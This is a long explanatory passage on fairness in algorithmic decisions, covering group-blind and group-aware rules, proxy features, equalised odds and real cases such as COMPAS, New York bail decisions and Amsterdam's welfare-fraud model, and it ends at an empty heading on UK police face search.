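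What would help the blind bank is a clue to the group, even one that has nothing to do with repayment. Suppose it learns each applicant's postcode. Some postcodes are mostly group A and others mostly group B, but within each group, good borrowers and future defaulters are equally likely to live in either kind. The bank can now follow every report from the mostly-B postcodes and reverse some of those from the mostly-A ones at random. Choosing the share of reversals to equalise the error rates gives these results:

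| Share of each group living where their own group is the majority | Reports the bank reverses in mostly-A postcodes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 21.4% |
| 80% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10.0% |

Even the weak clue in the first row cuts the error from 50% to 21.4%. A lender that must be group-blind and also equalise its errors therefore has a reason to collect data that indirectly reveals people's groups. Lipton and colleagues make the same objection to rules trained to equalise acceptance rates, because such training rewards designers for adding features that predict the group, whether or not they predict the outcome.

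### How proxies bring group treatment back

Lipton and colleagues argue that this kind of training indirectly leads to different treatment of the groups. If the features fully reveal a person's group, a blind rule can make the same decisions as a group-aware one, and they see no reason to consider it less suspect.

If the features only partly reveal the group, the rule treats people according to which group they resemble. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 invented job candidates. Employers had always hired on work experience alone, and the men averaged about 11 years of experience, compared with 5 for the women. The data also included hair length, and the women tended to have longer hair. They then applied a training method by Zafar and colleagues that pushes a group-blind rule towards equal hiring rates.

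The trained rule hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring people with long hair. This helped women as a group but harmed some of the best-qualified women. Several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short. The rule also hired some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under the old practice.

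That example concerns equal hiring rates, but the postcode example shows that equal error rates can do the same kind of harm. These are the shares of wrong decisions when 60% of each group live where their own group is the majority:

| | Lives in a mostly-A postcode | Lives in a mostly-B postcode | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35.7% | 0% | 21.4% |
| Group B | 38.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% |

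Before the correction, the bank was wrong about 10% of group B, wherever they lived. After it, the bank was wrong about 39% of the group B members who lived among group A, and no more accurate about the rest. A group-aware bank would have kept the error rate at 10% for all of group B and raised group A's to 10%.

### The accuracy theorem and the experiments

The main theorem in the paper by Lipton and colleagues is about acceptance rates. Suppose a blind rule accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B. A group-aware bank can accept the same shares by choosing the people in each group who are most likely to repay. If the blind rule accepts anyone else, it has rejected someone from the same group who was more likely to repay, so it is less accurate. Separate thresholds also rank the members of each group by their chance of repaying, which the hair-length rule did not.

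Lipton and colleagues note that the most accurate rule with equal *false positive* rates also has separate thresholds, but that their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity. Some of the argument still applies, because a group-aware bank can ignore the group, so its best rule under any error-rate criterion is at least as accurate as the best blind one. Under equal opportunity, a group-aware bank uses one threshold per group, so it never rejects an applicant while lending to someone in the same group who is less likely to repay. A blind rule can do this whenever the two applicants resemble different groups.

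All of this assumes that the bank knows each person's true chance of repaying. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that estimates may be poor in practice, especially when one group is badly represented in the data.

The experiments by Lipton and colleagues, like the theorem, concern acceptance rates. They used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The features predicted gender only weakly. Given one woman and one man at random, a model would rank the woman as more likely to be female 59% of the time.

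Training for equal admission rates changed the predicted decision for 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, all of whom had other features that resembled men's. The women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, which is only slightly higher, but they could also reach about 100% while losing less than one further point of accuracy.

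On five public datasets the differences were often larger. Here are the ratios of one group's acceptance rate to the other's, where 100% means equal rates:

| Prediction | No correction | Blind rule trained for equal rates | Separate thresholds, same accuracy as the blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
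| Employee leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The method by Zafar and colleagues is an approximation, and twice it slightly widened the gap in error rates between groups. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the method rather than from group-blindness.

### The case for blind rules

A defender of blind rules can cite the census data, where Hou and Zhang found no measurable loss from blindness. Gaps in large datasets may often be reduced with little loss of accuracy, because many rules are nearly equally accurate and a designer with group data can pick one with a smaller gap. Zeng and colleagues' finding that each further reduction loses more accuracy supports doing this in moderation. The worst results in this section come from requiring a blind rule to remove the gap entirely.

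A designer can also leave out hair length and restrict the rule to features with a clear bearing on the outcome. Lipton and colleagues agree that a normal hiring algorithm would not knowingly include hair length. But with only work experience to go on, a blind rule may be unable to equalise the error rates, as in the income case, and the designer must then accept some of the gap.

Unlike separate thresholds, blind rules also guarantee that two people with identical applications are judged by the same standard, whatever their group. For someone who thinks race or sex should never change a decision about a person, this may justify losing a good deal of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues themselves say that openly treating groups differently can look like discrimination, and mention the dispute over Asian students at American universities. Applicants to a bank that uses a blind rule also don't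 have to state their group, and a loan officer who doesn't know it can't misuse it.

This defence is strongest when the remaining features are relevant to the outcome and the gap is small. It is much weaker when the rule depends on features like the postcodes in the example, because the rule then treats applicants with equally good prospects differently if they resemble a group, even when they don't belong to it.

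### Why even a blind rule needs group data

To calculate the sliding threshold, the bank must know how common each set of features is among the good borrowers in each group, and it must measure the gap to choose λ. Hou and Zhang's method uses the recorded groups of past applicants for both steps. Zeng and colleagues do not address training without this information, which they call a very different problem that may require inferring the group.

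In van Rooyen's example, a bank without group labels can't tell whether following a report meets equalised odds. One kind of report is wrong for 5% of everyone, which meets the criterion, and the other is wrong for 10% of group B alone, which doesn't. The bank sees the same data in both cases, because 95% of people with a favourable report repay, and so do 5% of those with an unfavourable one.

Checking a finished rule takes a lot of data. If a bank accepts about 80% of good borrowers and checks 100 of them from each group, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that to two points takes about 3,000 from each group. Hou and Zhang's formal guarantee makes no assumptions about the population, but with the constants in their proof, a 10-point limit at 95% confidence would need more than 50 million good borrowers from each group. They didn't try to find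 the smallest constants, and they used a much smaller safety margin in their experiments.

An auditor who lacks group labels could try to guess them, but this can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the two groups have equally many good borrowers, the guesses are right 80% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions. A true gap of 20 points would then look like 12 points. The error can be much worse if the bank's rule relies on the same clues as the auditor. In the postcode example where 60% of each group live in postcodes where their group is the majority, the bank accepts 78.6% of good borrowers in both groups. An auditor who used postcode as a proxy for group would find that the bank accepts 63% of good borrowers in mostly-A postcodes and 94% in mostly-B ones, and would wrongly report a 31-point gap between the groups.

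## Tests on recorded data

Estimating how much accuracy a real lender would lose by equalizing error rates requires real data, and researchers usually use records of past cases whose outcomes are known. They fit several decision rules on part of the records and apply them to the rest. Then they compare how accurate each rule is and how far its error rates differ between groups. This method tests every rule on the same people without denying anyone a loan.

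### The credit-score study of 2016

Hardt and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that named equalised odds. They used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The people sampled were Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at exactly this rate. Lending to a defaulter then costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid (82 divided by 18). They worked out the most profitable thresholds under five policies:

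| Policy | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing; it sets each group's threshold where 82% don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Accept the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in every group | 80.2% |
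| Equal acceptance | Accept the same share of every group | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs this lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, Black people are then much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. One reason is the base-rate effect described earlier, which lowers the scores even of people who repay. Another is that the score predicted default less well for the minority groups than for White people. A lender that needs 82% of its borrowers at the cut-off to repay refuses anyone whose record leaves much doubt, so when the score predicts poorly, the lender refuses many people who would have repaid.

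Black non-defaulters do not benefit from a lender knowing their race if the lender uses it only to make money. Under the unconstrained policy, which sets a separate threshold for each group, they were also much less likely to qualify for a loan than other non-defaulters. Under equal acceptance rates, they were more likely to qualify.

Equalised odds cost the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 7.2% for equal opportunity. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still benefit from its better predictions about White applicants by refusing more of their defaulters. Equalised odds prevents this, so the lender's decisions about every group have to be as inaccurate as those about the group it predicts worst. The lender also becomes more cautious, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in all four groups.

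The profit figures are for a hypothetical lender and are not estimates for a real one. An 18% chance of defaulting on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure, default on any account, because it made the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity easier to see. Their data consisted only of score distributions and default rates for each group, so they could only test policies that set thresholds on an existing score, not a group-blind rule trained to equalise errors.

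### Separate thresholds against fairness-aware training

Hundreds of later papers proposed alternatives to separate thresholds. Some alter the training data, and others build the fairness constraint into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two flaws made many of the comparisons unreliable. Researchers often compared a method that allows a small gap in error rates with thresholds that allow none. They also gave the competing methods different models, so a method could win because its model predicted better.

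Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 30 percentage points, and model B is 77% accurate with a gap of 5 points. Neither is clearly better. To compare them, Cruz and Hardt use *unprocessing*, which keeps B's scores but chooses new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy alone. If B then reaches only 78%, its scores are worse than A's. Alternatively, one can choose thresholds for A that reduce its gap to 5 points and compare its accuracy with B's original 77%.

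Cruz and Hardt applied this idea to 11,000 models across eleven tests. Ten tests used five datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey, a census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and changes of address. They ran each task once with four racial groups and once with only Black and White people. The eleventh test used 49,075 records from a medical survey to predict who would use health services heavily.

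For each test, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of four standard learning methods and five fairness methods. They unprocessed all the models on a separate validation set and picked the most accurate one. They then set a threshold for each group on that model's scores, repeating this for every permitted gap in steps of one percentage point. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Finally, they compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

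In all 11 tests, setting a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap in error rates, within the margin of error. This agrees with the theorem that correcting a nearly ideal score gives a nearly ideal rule. The correction fails badly in Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples, but no such failure occurred in these tests. Setting the thresholds usually took seconds, while training with one of the strongest fairness-aware methods took at least ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

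Fairness-aware training sometimes helped, however. With four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method in three of the five census tasks. Those methods had found slightly better scores, perhaps because they used more computing time. The two-group tests were also less demanding than they look, because the best unconstrained model already had a gap below 10 points in four of the five census tasks. The medical results had wide margins of error because the sample was small.

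How to interpret this comparison depends on whether the rival models had race as an input when they made decisions. Most of them probably did, because the census features include race, although Cruz and Hardt do not say so explicitly. In that case, the study compares different ways of using race, and separate thresholds perform best. If some rivals did not have race as an input, part of their disadvantage may come from that rather than from how they were trained. Either way, the winning method requires every applicant's race. The study therefore doesn't help a lender that is not allowed to use race, and it doesn't measure how much worse the best group-blind rule would perform.

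In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Cruz and Hardt give an example of how much accuracy is lost by requiring exact equality. Accuracy was 80.1% with no constraint, 79.9% with a permitted gap of five points and 77.6% with no gap. Nearly all the loss came from removing the last five points. When a small gap is allowed, each group can stay close to its own best threshold, and the rule may not need to randomise.

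### Group-aware and group-blind methods in newer benchmarks

A test by Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, contains an accidental experiment on blindness. Narla analysed the same 18,692 law-school records twice, to predict who would pass the bar exam. One version kept race among the model's inputs and the other removed it. Both then used Fairlearn, one of the toolkits mentioned earlier, to set separate thresholds by race for equalised odds:

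| Model | Race an input to the model? | Gap before | Gap after separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 54.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Logistic regression | No | 54.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 52.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Gradient boosting | No | 51.8 points | 1.6 points |

Removing race from the inputs left the original gap almost unchanged, presumably because the other features carried much the same information. Using race to set the thresholds removed most of the gap, whether or not race was also an input to the model. The blind models were not trained to equalise error rates, so a better blind rule may exist.

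Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, compare several corrections on three datasets: COMPAS; Adult, an older set of census records for predicting income; and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to predict whether a face carries the label "attractive". The groups are Black and White defendants in COMPAS, and men and women in the other two. In this table, each cell gives the accuracy and then the gap, which here is the difference in true positive rates *plus* the difference in false positive rates:

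| Method | Correction uses the group when deciding? | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 65.6% / 38.9 | 85.2% / 20.7 | 82.7% / 26.4 |
| Hardt and colleagues' correction | Yes | 62.3% / 9.9 | 82.1% / 10.8 | 79.6% / 11.8 |
| Separate thresholds, later method | Yes | 63.6% / 2.2 | 82.1% / 3.0 | 80.8% / 5.5 |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | No | 63.7% / 3.3 | 83.2% / 5.4 | 81.2% / 4.8 |
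| Retraining the last layer (SELF) | No | 63.7% / 5.0 | 83.5% / 7.1 | 81.7% / 4.1 |
| Retraining with a term for each group (Chai and colleagues) | Yes | 63.9% / 1.0 | 83.5% / 3.1 | 81.5% / 3.0 |

DFR and SELF retrain the final layer of a neural network on a different selection of examples, and the network doesn't receive anyone's group as an input when it makes a decision. On the photographs, they did about as well as the methods that use group at that stage. This is weak support for blindness, because a photograph of a face usually reveals the person's sex, and the network can respond to that without a label. On Adult, the group-aware retraining method was as accurate as SELF and had a gap four points smaller.

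In the table, retraining beats separate thresholds on Adult by more than a point of accuracy at about the same gap. This does not necessarily contradict Cruz and Hardt, because Chai and colleagues did not unprocess the competing models, and the retrained network may produce better scores. Cruz and Hardt also did not test on images.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that access to group labels helps, though how much depends on the data. *FairNet* (2025) sorts methods by whether they have group labels both in training and at decision time, only in training, or not at all. It reports that fairness generally improves with more access, though accuracy does not necessarily fall without it. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the difference between group-aware and group-blind versions of the same methods was larger on COMPAS than on the other dataset, probably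 because COMPAS is small, which makes it hard to estimate people's groups and outcomes from their features. That explanation fits Hou and Zhang's finding that group-blindness made no measurable difference on nearly 49,000 census records.

### Whether equal error rates last on new data

A rule can have equal error rates on the records used to build it but unequal ones on new records. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) calls this "fairness overfitting", by analogy with models that memorise their training data. Hardt and colleagues' correction is designed to make error rates exactly equal, but it left gaps of 10 to 12 points in the table above.

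Some of that is due to chance. The COMPAS test set has about 1,230 people, and in a sample of that size, a rule with equal true error rates would show a gap of about six points on this measure. The one- and two-point gaps on COMPAS are smaller than that, so the ranking of the better methods means little. On CelebA, which has about 40,000 test photographs, chance would account for only about one point. Chai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between training and test data, because the correction may not be able to reach the same pair of error rates on the test data as on the training data.

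Narla's tests point to the same cause. Narla tested two or three models in each of eight evaluations, which drew on seven independent data sources, for a total of 21 combinations. Fairlearn's correction for equalised odds narrowed the gap in 15 combinations and widened it in 6. Of the 14 that started with a gap above 10 points, only 4 ended below 10 points, and all 4 used the law-school records.

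The correction chose its thresholds on the same records that had trained the model. This is especially risky with a random forest, which can fit its training records almost perfectly and so appear to make hardly any errors on them. When a random forest was corrected for equal *acceptance* rates on one set of student records, its gap grew from 24 points to 36 on new data. When Narla chose the thresholds on records that had not been used to train the model, the gap fell to less than one point. But this change made the improvements smaller for the other two types of model.

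Very small groups distort the results in a different way. Narla's COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The usual measure compares the highest group error rate with the lowest, and a group of one person can only have an error rate of 0% or 100%. For one model, the initial gap in error rates was 100 percentage points with these groups and 29.6 without them. Excluding them makes the measure more stable, but it then provides no information about whether the rule treats their members well.

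Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, add that thresholds estimated from small samples are sensitive to noise, and that the constraints can become impossible to satisfy. Their method first picks target error rates from each group's ROC curve, then adjusts decisions to match them. On COMPAS and census income data, it kept acceptance rates, error rates and precision all approximately equal while changing only a few decisions. The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality on all three, so this result depends on how large a gap counts as approximately equal.

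A strict limit on the gap between groups can make a rule useless even with plenty of data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections for systems that warn colleges about struggling students, using 42,138 records for the final test. One method could keep its gap between residency groups within 0.05 only by flagging nobody. Relaxing the limit to 0.10 made the method usable, but it then changed very little.

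### What the records leave out

All these tests assume that people would behave the same way under a different rule. If a lender relaxed its threshold for one group, more people from that group might apply, or borrowers in the group might try harder to keep up their payments. The tests also hold the lender's behaviour fixed. The 80.2% figure in the credit study applies only if the lender keeps the same score, so it isn't evidence for or against Hardt and colleagues' argument that the lost profit would lead the lender to collect better data.

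The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Take the bank from the first section, which accepts 24 of 30 good borrowers in group B and 14 of 70 future defaulters. Suppose the records wrongly list six of the good borrowers as defaulters, and the bank accepted them at the usual rate of 80%. The false positive rate in group B would then appear to be about 25%, though the true rate is 20%, as in group A. A designer who closed this apparent gap would make the true error rates unequal. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their study because earlier work had found serious problems with its data collection, including biased measurements. In CelebA the outcome is a matter of taste, so an error is only a disagreement with the person who labelled the photograph.

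Lenders don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Suppose a past lender accepted every good borrower in group A but only the 15 safest of 30 in group B. A new rule accepts 80% of good borrowers in group A. In group B it accepts 14 of those 15, but only 4 of the 15 whom the past lender refused. A test on the past lender's records would give true positive rates of 80% for group A and 93% for group B, so the rule would appear to favour group B. The real rate in group B is 18 of 30, or 60%.

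Narla's consumer lending data have this problem because they contain only loans that someone made. Hardt and colleagues partly avoided it by counting default on any account, which a credit bureau can observe even if a particular lender would have refused the person. But this outcome differs from the one a lender cares about, and the data still leave out people without a credit score.

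## Error rates of systems in use

A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, much as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers who study systems in use have to work around such gaps. Unusually detailed figures are available for four cases: a risk score for defendants in Florida, bail judges in New York City, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, and the face search that British police run on their custody photographs.

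### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS calculates its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or officials answer from criminal records. None of the questions asks for the defendant's race, so the score is group-blind with respect to race. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept the exact formula secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that started the dispute.

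The journalists explain their test in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people who had received a score before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Someone counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 and above, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as "higher risk". They had two years of information on 7,214 people, most of them Black or White:

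| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision of the higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

A stricter cut-off of 8 lowered the false positive rates to 16% and 5%, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio. The separate score for violent crime had false positive rates of 38% and 18%, and only a fifth of the people it marked as higher risk later committed a violent offence.

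ProPublica also controlled for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Since COMPAS doesn't ask about race, the difference presumably comes from answers that correlate with it.

Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because its precision was about the same for both groups. ProPublica answered that this reflects the perspective of the judges who use the scores, and that the tool looks very different to a defendant it wrongly marks as a future criminal. Both sides read the same table correctly, but with these base rates, the tool can't have both equal precision and equal error rates across the groups.

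The table contains a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. Keeping the reoffenders raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, ProPublica's preferred measures, because each is calculated from people with only one outcome. It had more effect on the base rates of 51% and 39% quoted earlier and on precision, Northpointe's preferred measure, which is calculated from people with both outcomes.

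Camp reanalysed the data at every possible cut-off. COMPAS roughly meets the conditions of his theorem, so the theorem predicts a higher false positive rate for Black defendants at every cut-off. Given the base rates in the table, either the false negative rates must differ by a factor of at least 1.31 or the false positive rates by a factor of at least 1.25. At ProPublica's cut-off, the false negative rates differ by a factor of 1.70 and the false positive rates by a factor of 1.91.

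To show why he distrusts such gaps, Camp imagines a county that arrests Black residents far more often for minor offences. Suppose, using the table's figures, that police had arrested another 1,640 Black residents, who all scored low and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall to 23%, the same as for White defendants, so unfair policing would make the tool look fairer without changing anyone's score in the original data.

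The same doubt applies to calibration, because the recorded outcome is an arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a score can be calibrated for arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

ProPublica didn't test a remedy, but its counts are enough to work out Hardt and colleagues' correction for a yes-or-no rule. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the best correction changes a random 14.5% of Black defendants' higher-risk labels to low, and a random 19.4% of White defendants' low-risk labels to higher risk. Both error rates then come to 38% in both groups:

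| Wrong labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 688 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 349 | 570 |
| Black defendants who reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 731 |
| White defendants who reoffended, labelled low risk | 461 | 371 |
| Total | 2,147 | 2,360 |

With the correction, 117 fewer Black defendants and 221 more White defendants are wrongly labelled higher risk. Separate thresholds on the ten-point score should do better than these coin flips, but they would also treat Black defendants more leniently than White defendants with the same score. If the county kept a cut-off of 5 for White defendants and matched only the false positive rates, the cut-off for Black defendants would have to be between 5 and 8. A Black defendant and a White defendant who both score 5 are about equally likely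 to reoffend, yet only the White defendant would count as higher risk.

All these figures describe labels, and ProPublica did not measure how judges acted on them. Jail also affects the outcomes, since a detained person has little chance to commit the new offence that the score predicts. To study judges' decisions, researchers need a way to estimate whether detained people would have reoffended if released.

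### Bail judges in New York City

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The judges could see a defendant's race but were not allowed to base the decision on it. They released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. A false positive is the detention of someone who would not have committed misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

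The city rotates its judges between shifts, and defendants usually see whichever judge is sitting shortly after their arrest. Within a court and period, every judge therefore gets a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the average for the whole group. No judge does this, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released them all.

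Those two numbers are enough to calculate the error rates:

$$\text{release rate among people who would behave}=\frac{\text{share of all defendants who go free and behave}}{1-\text{average misconduct risk}}.$$

For White defendants, 56.3% of the whole group went free and behaved, and an estimated 65.4% would have behaved if released. Judges therefore released 86.1% of the White defendants who would have behaved. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

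| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Went free and behaved | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Went free and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| False negative rate | 59.0% | 53.0% |

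The table is a rough version that ignores differences between courtrooms and periods. Arnold and colleagues adjust for those differences and find a release-rate gap of 6.8 percentage points. They then average the gap among defendants who would commit misconduct if released and the gap among those who would not, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants. The result is 4.2 points (4.7 in the rough table), so about 62% of the difference in release rates remains between people with the same misconduct potential. This average could be zero if the two gaps had opposite signs and cancelled out, so it is a weaker test than equalised odds. Here both gaps have the same sign, though the separate estimates are imprecise.

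The extrapolation is the obvious weak point. Arnold and colleagues tried two other curves, and both gave a gap of 5.4 points instead of 4.2. They also calculated limits without a curve, using judges who release 90% of defendants, and found that the gap must lie between about 4 and 7 points. For the gap to disappear, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to be likely to commit misconduct, assuming the figure for White defendants is right. The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, which is plausible for hearings that last a few minutes but impossible to prove.

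Unlike ProPublica's regression, the main estimate doesn't control for criminal record. Past policing may have given Black defendants longer records than White defendants who pose the same risk, and a judge who relies on records carries that difference into release decisions. Controlling for the record and the charge would hide that part of the gap, which is 0.7 points. The misconduct itself may also reflect how police treat people, as Arnold and colleagues acknowledge, so equal release rates at equal misconduct potential wouldn't make the whole system fair.

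In their statistical model, the gap comes partly from racial bias and partly from judges using race, or characteristics correlated with it, as evidence of risk. They simulated requiring judges to meet separate release quotas for Black and White defendants. Quotas for every judge almost eliminated the gap, and quotas for only the most discriminatory judges reduced it by 36%. Quotas that equalized the raw release rates slightly overcorrected, disadvantaging White defendants. New York did not try any of these quotas on real defendants.

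### A bail score that never sees race

Replacing the judges with a race-blind formula would not have solved the problem. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the same city's records to build a typical risk score from 12 features, which included earlier convictions and the type of charge but not race. Black defendants still scored 2.5 percentage points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential.

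A simple sum shows where the gap comes from. In a score that adds up weighted features,

$$\text{score gap}=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k,$$

where β is the weight on feature k and Γ is the racial gap in that feature among people with the same misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants were 10 points more likely than equally risky White defendants to have an earlier felony conviction, and a conviction added 20 points to the score. That feature alone would create a gap of 2 points.

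The correction removes each Γ from the features before the designer fits the score's weights. In the example, it would subtract 0.1 from the felony feature for every Black defendant, so a conviction would count as 0.9 and no conviction as −0.1. Finding Γ requires the outcomes of detained people, which Arnold and colleagues again estimate by extrapolating across judges. Computing the corrected score requires each defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues consider the score's legal standing unclear.

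They describe the result as a rare "free lunch", because the corrected score has no racial gap and its average squared error is 12.1% lower than the ordinary score's. But the improvement in accuracy comes from estimating outcomes for detained defendants as well as released ones. That step alone lowers the squared error by about 12.5% and barely changes the racial gap. Removing the gap then raises the error slightly.

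Arnold and colleagues also used the scores to recommend which defendants to release. With the ordinary score, at the city's usual detention rate, they recommended releasing about 5% fewer Black defendants than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. With the corrected score, the gap was relatively small. They found similar results when they fitted the correction using only released defendants, which matters for places that don't assign judges at random. Like the quotas, the corrected score has been tested only on past cases.

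### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam used a bias correction in live decisions about which welfare applications investigators should examine. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke. In that scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, with an algorithm helping to select them. Smart Check was meant to choose applications for investigation better than caseworkers did. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits.

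The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

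The journalists, from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, obtained the model and had the city run tests for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of these figures for the original model. The false negative rates and base rates follow from the others:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
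|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Base rate (application merited investigation) | 47% | 60% |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher recorded base rate has more false positives, fewer false negatives and flags that are more often correct. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The base rates come from city staff's judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

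The city chose to equalise the second row of the table, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it reasoned that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly. False positive rates can still differ when these shares are equal, because they count only blameless applicants, who may make up a smaller proportion of one group than of another. With equal shares and the base rates above, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would be about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation as a blameless Dutch one. The city's measure is easier to calculate in practice, because investigators need to check only the people the model flags. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had done nothing wrong.

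To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse among the others. The model still received no one's nationality, so the rule was group-blind and used group data only in training. On the test data, this made the shares of wrong flags almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. But the flag's precision now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

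Lighthouse Reports says such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems described earlier rule out only equality on every measure at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every new application in the city. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The bias by nationality had returned in the opposite direction. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city gave up the project in November.

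The model was probably inaccurate because more than half of the past cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A cut-off suited to the training data would therefore catch far too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but found the change in the direction of the bias harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the weights may have overcorrected. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could no longer check whether they would have done better on the same applications.

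### Police face search in the United Kingdom

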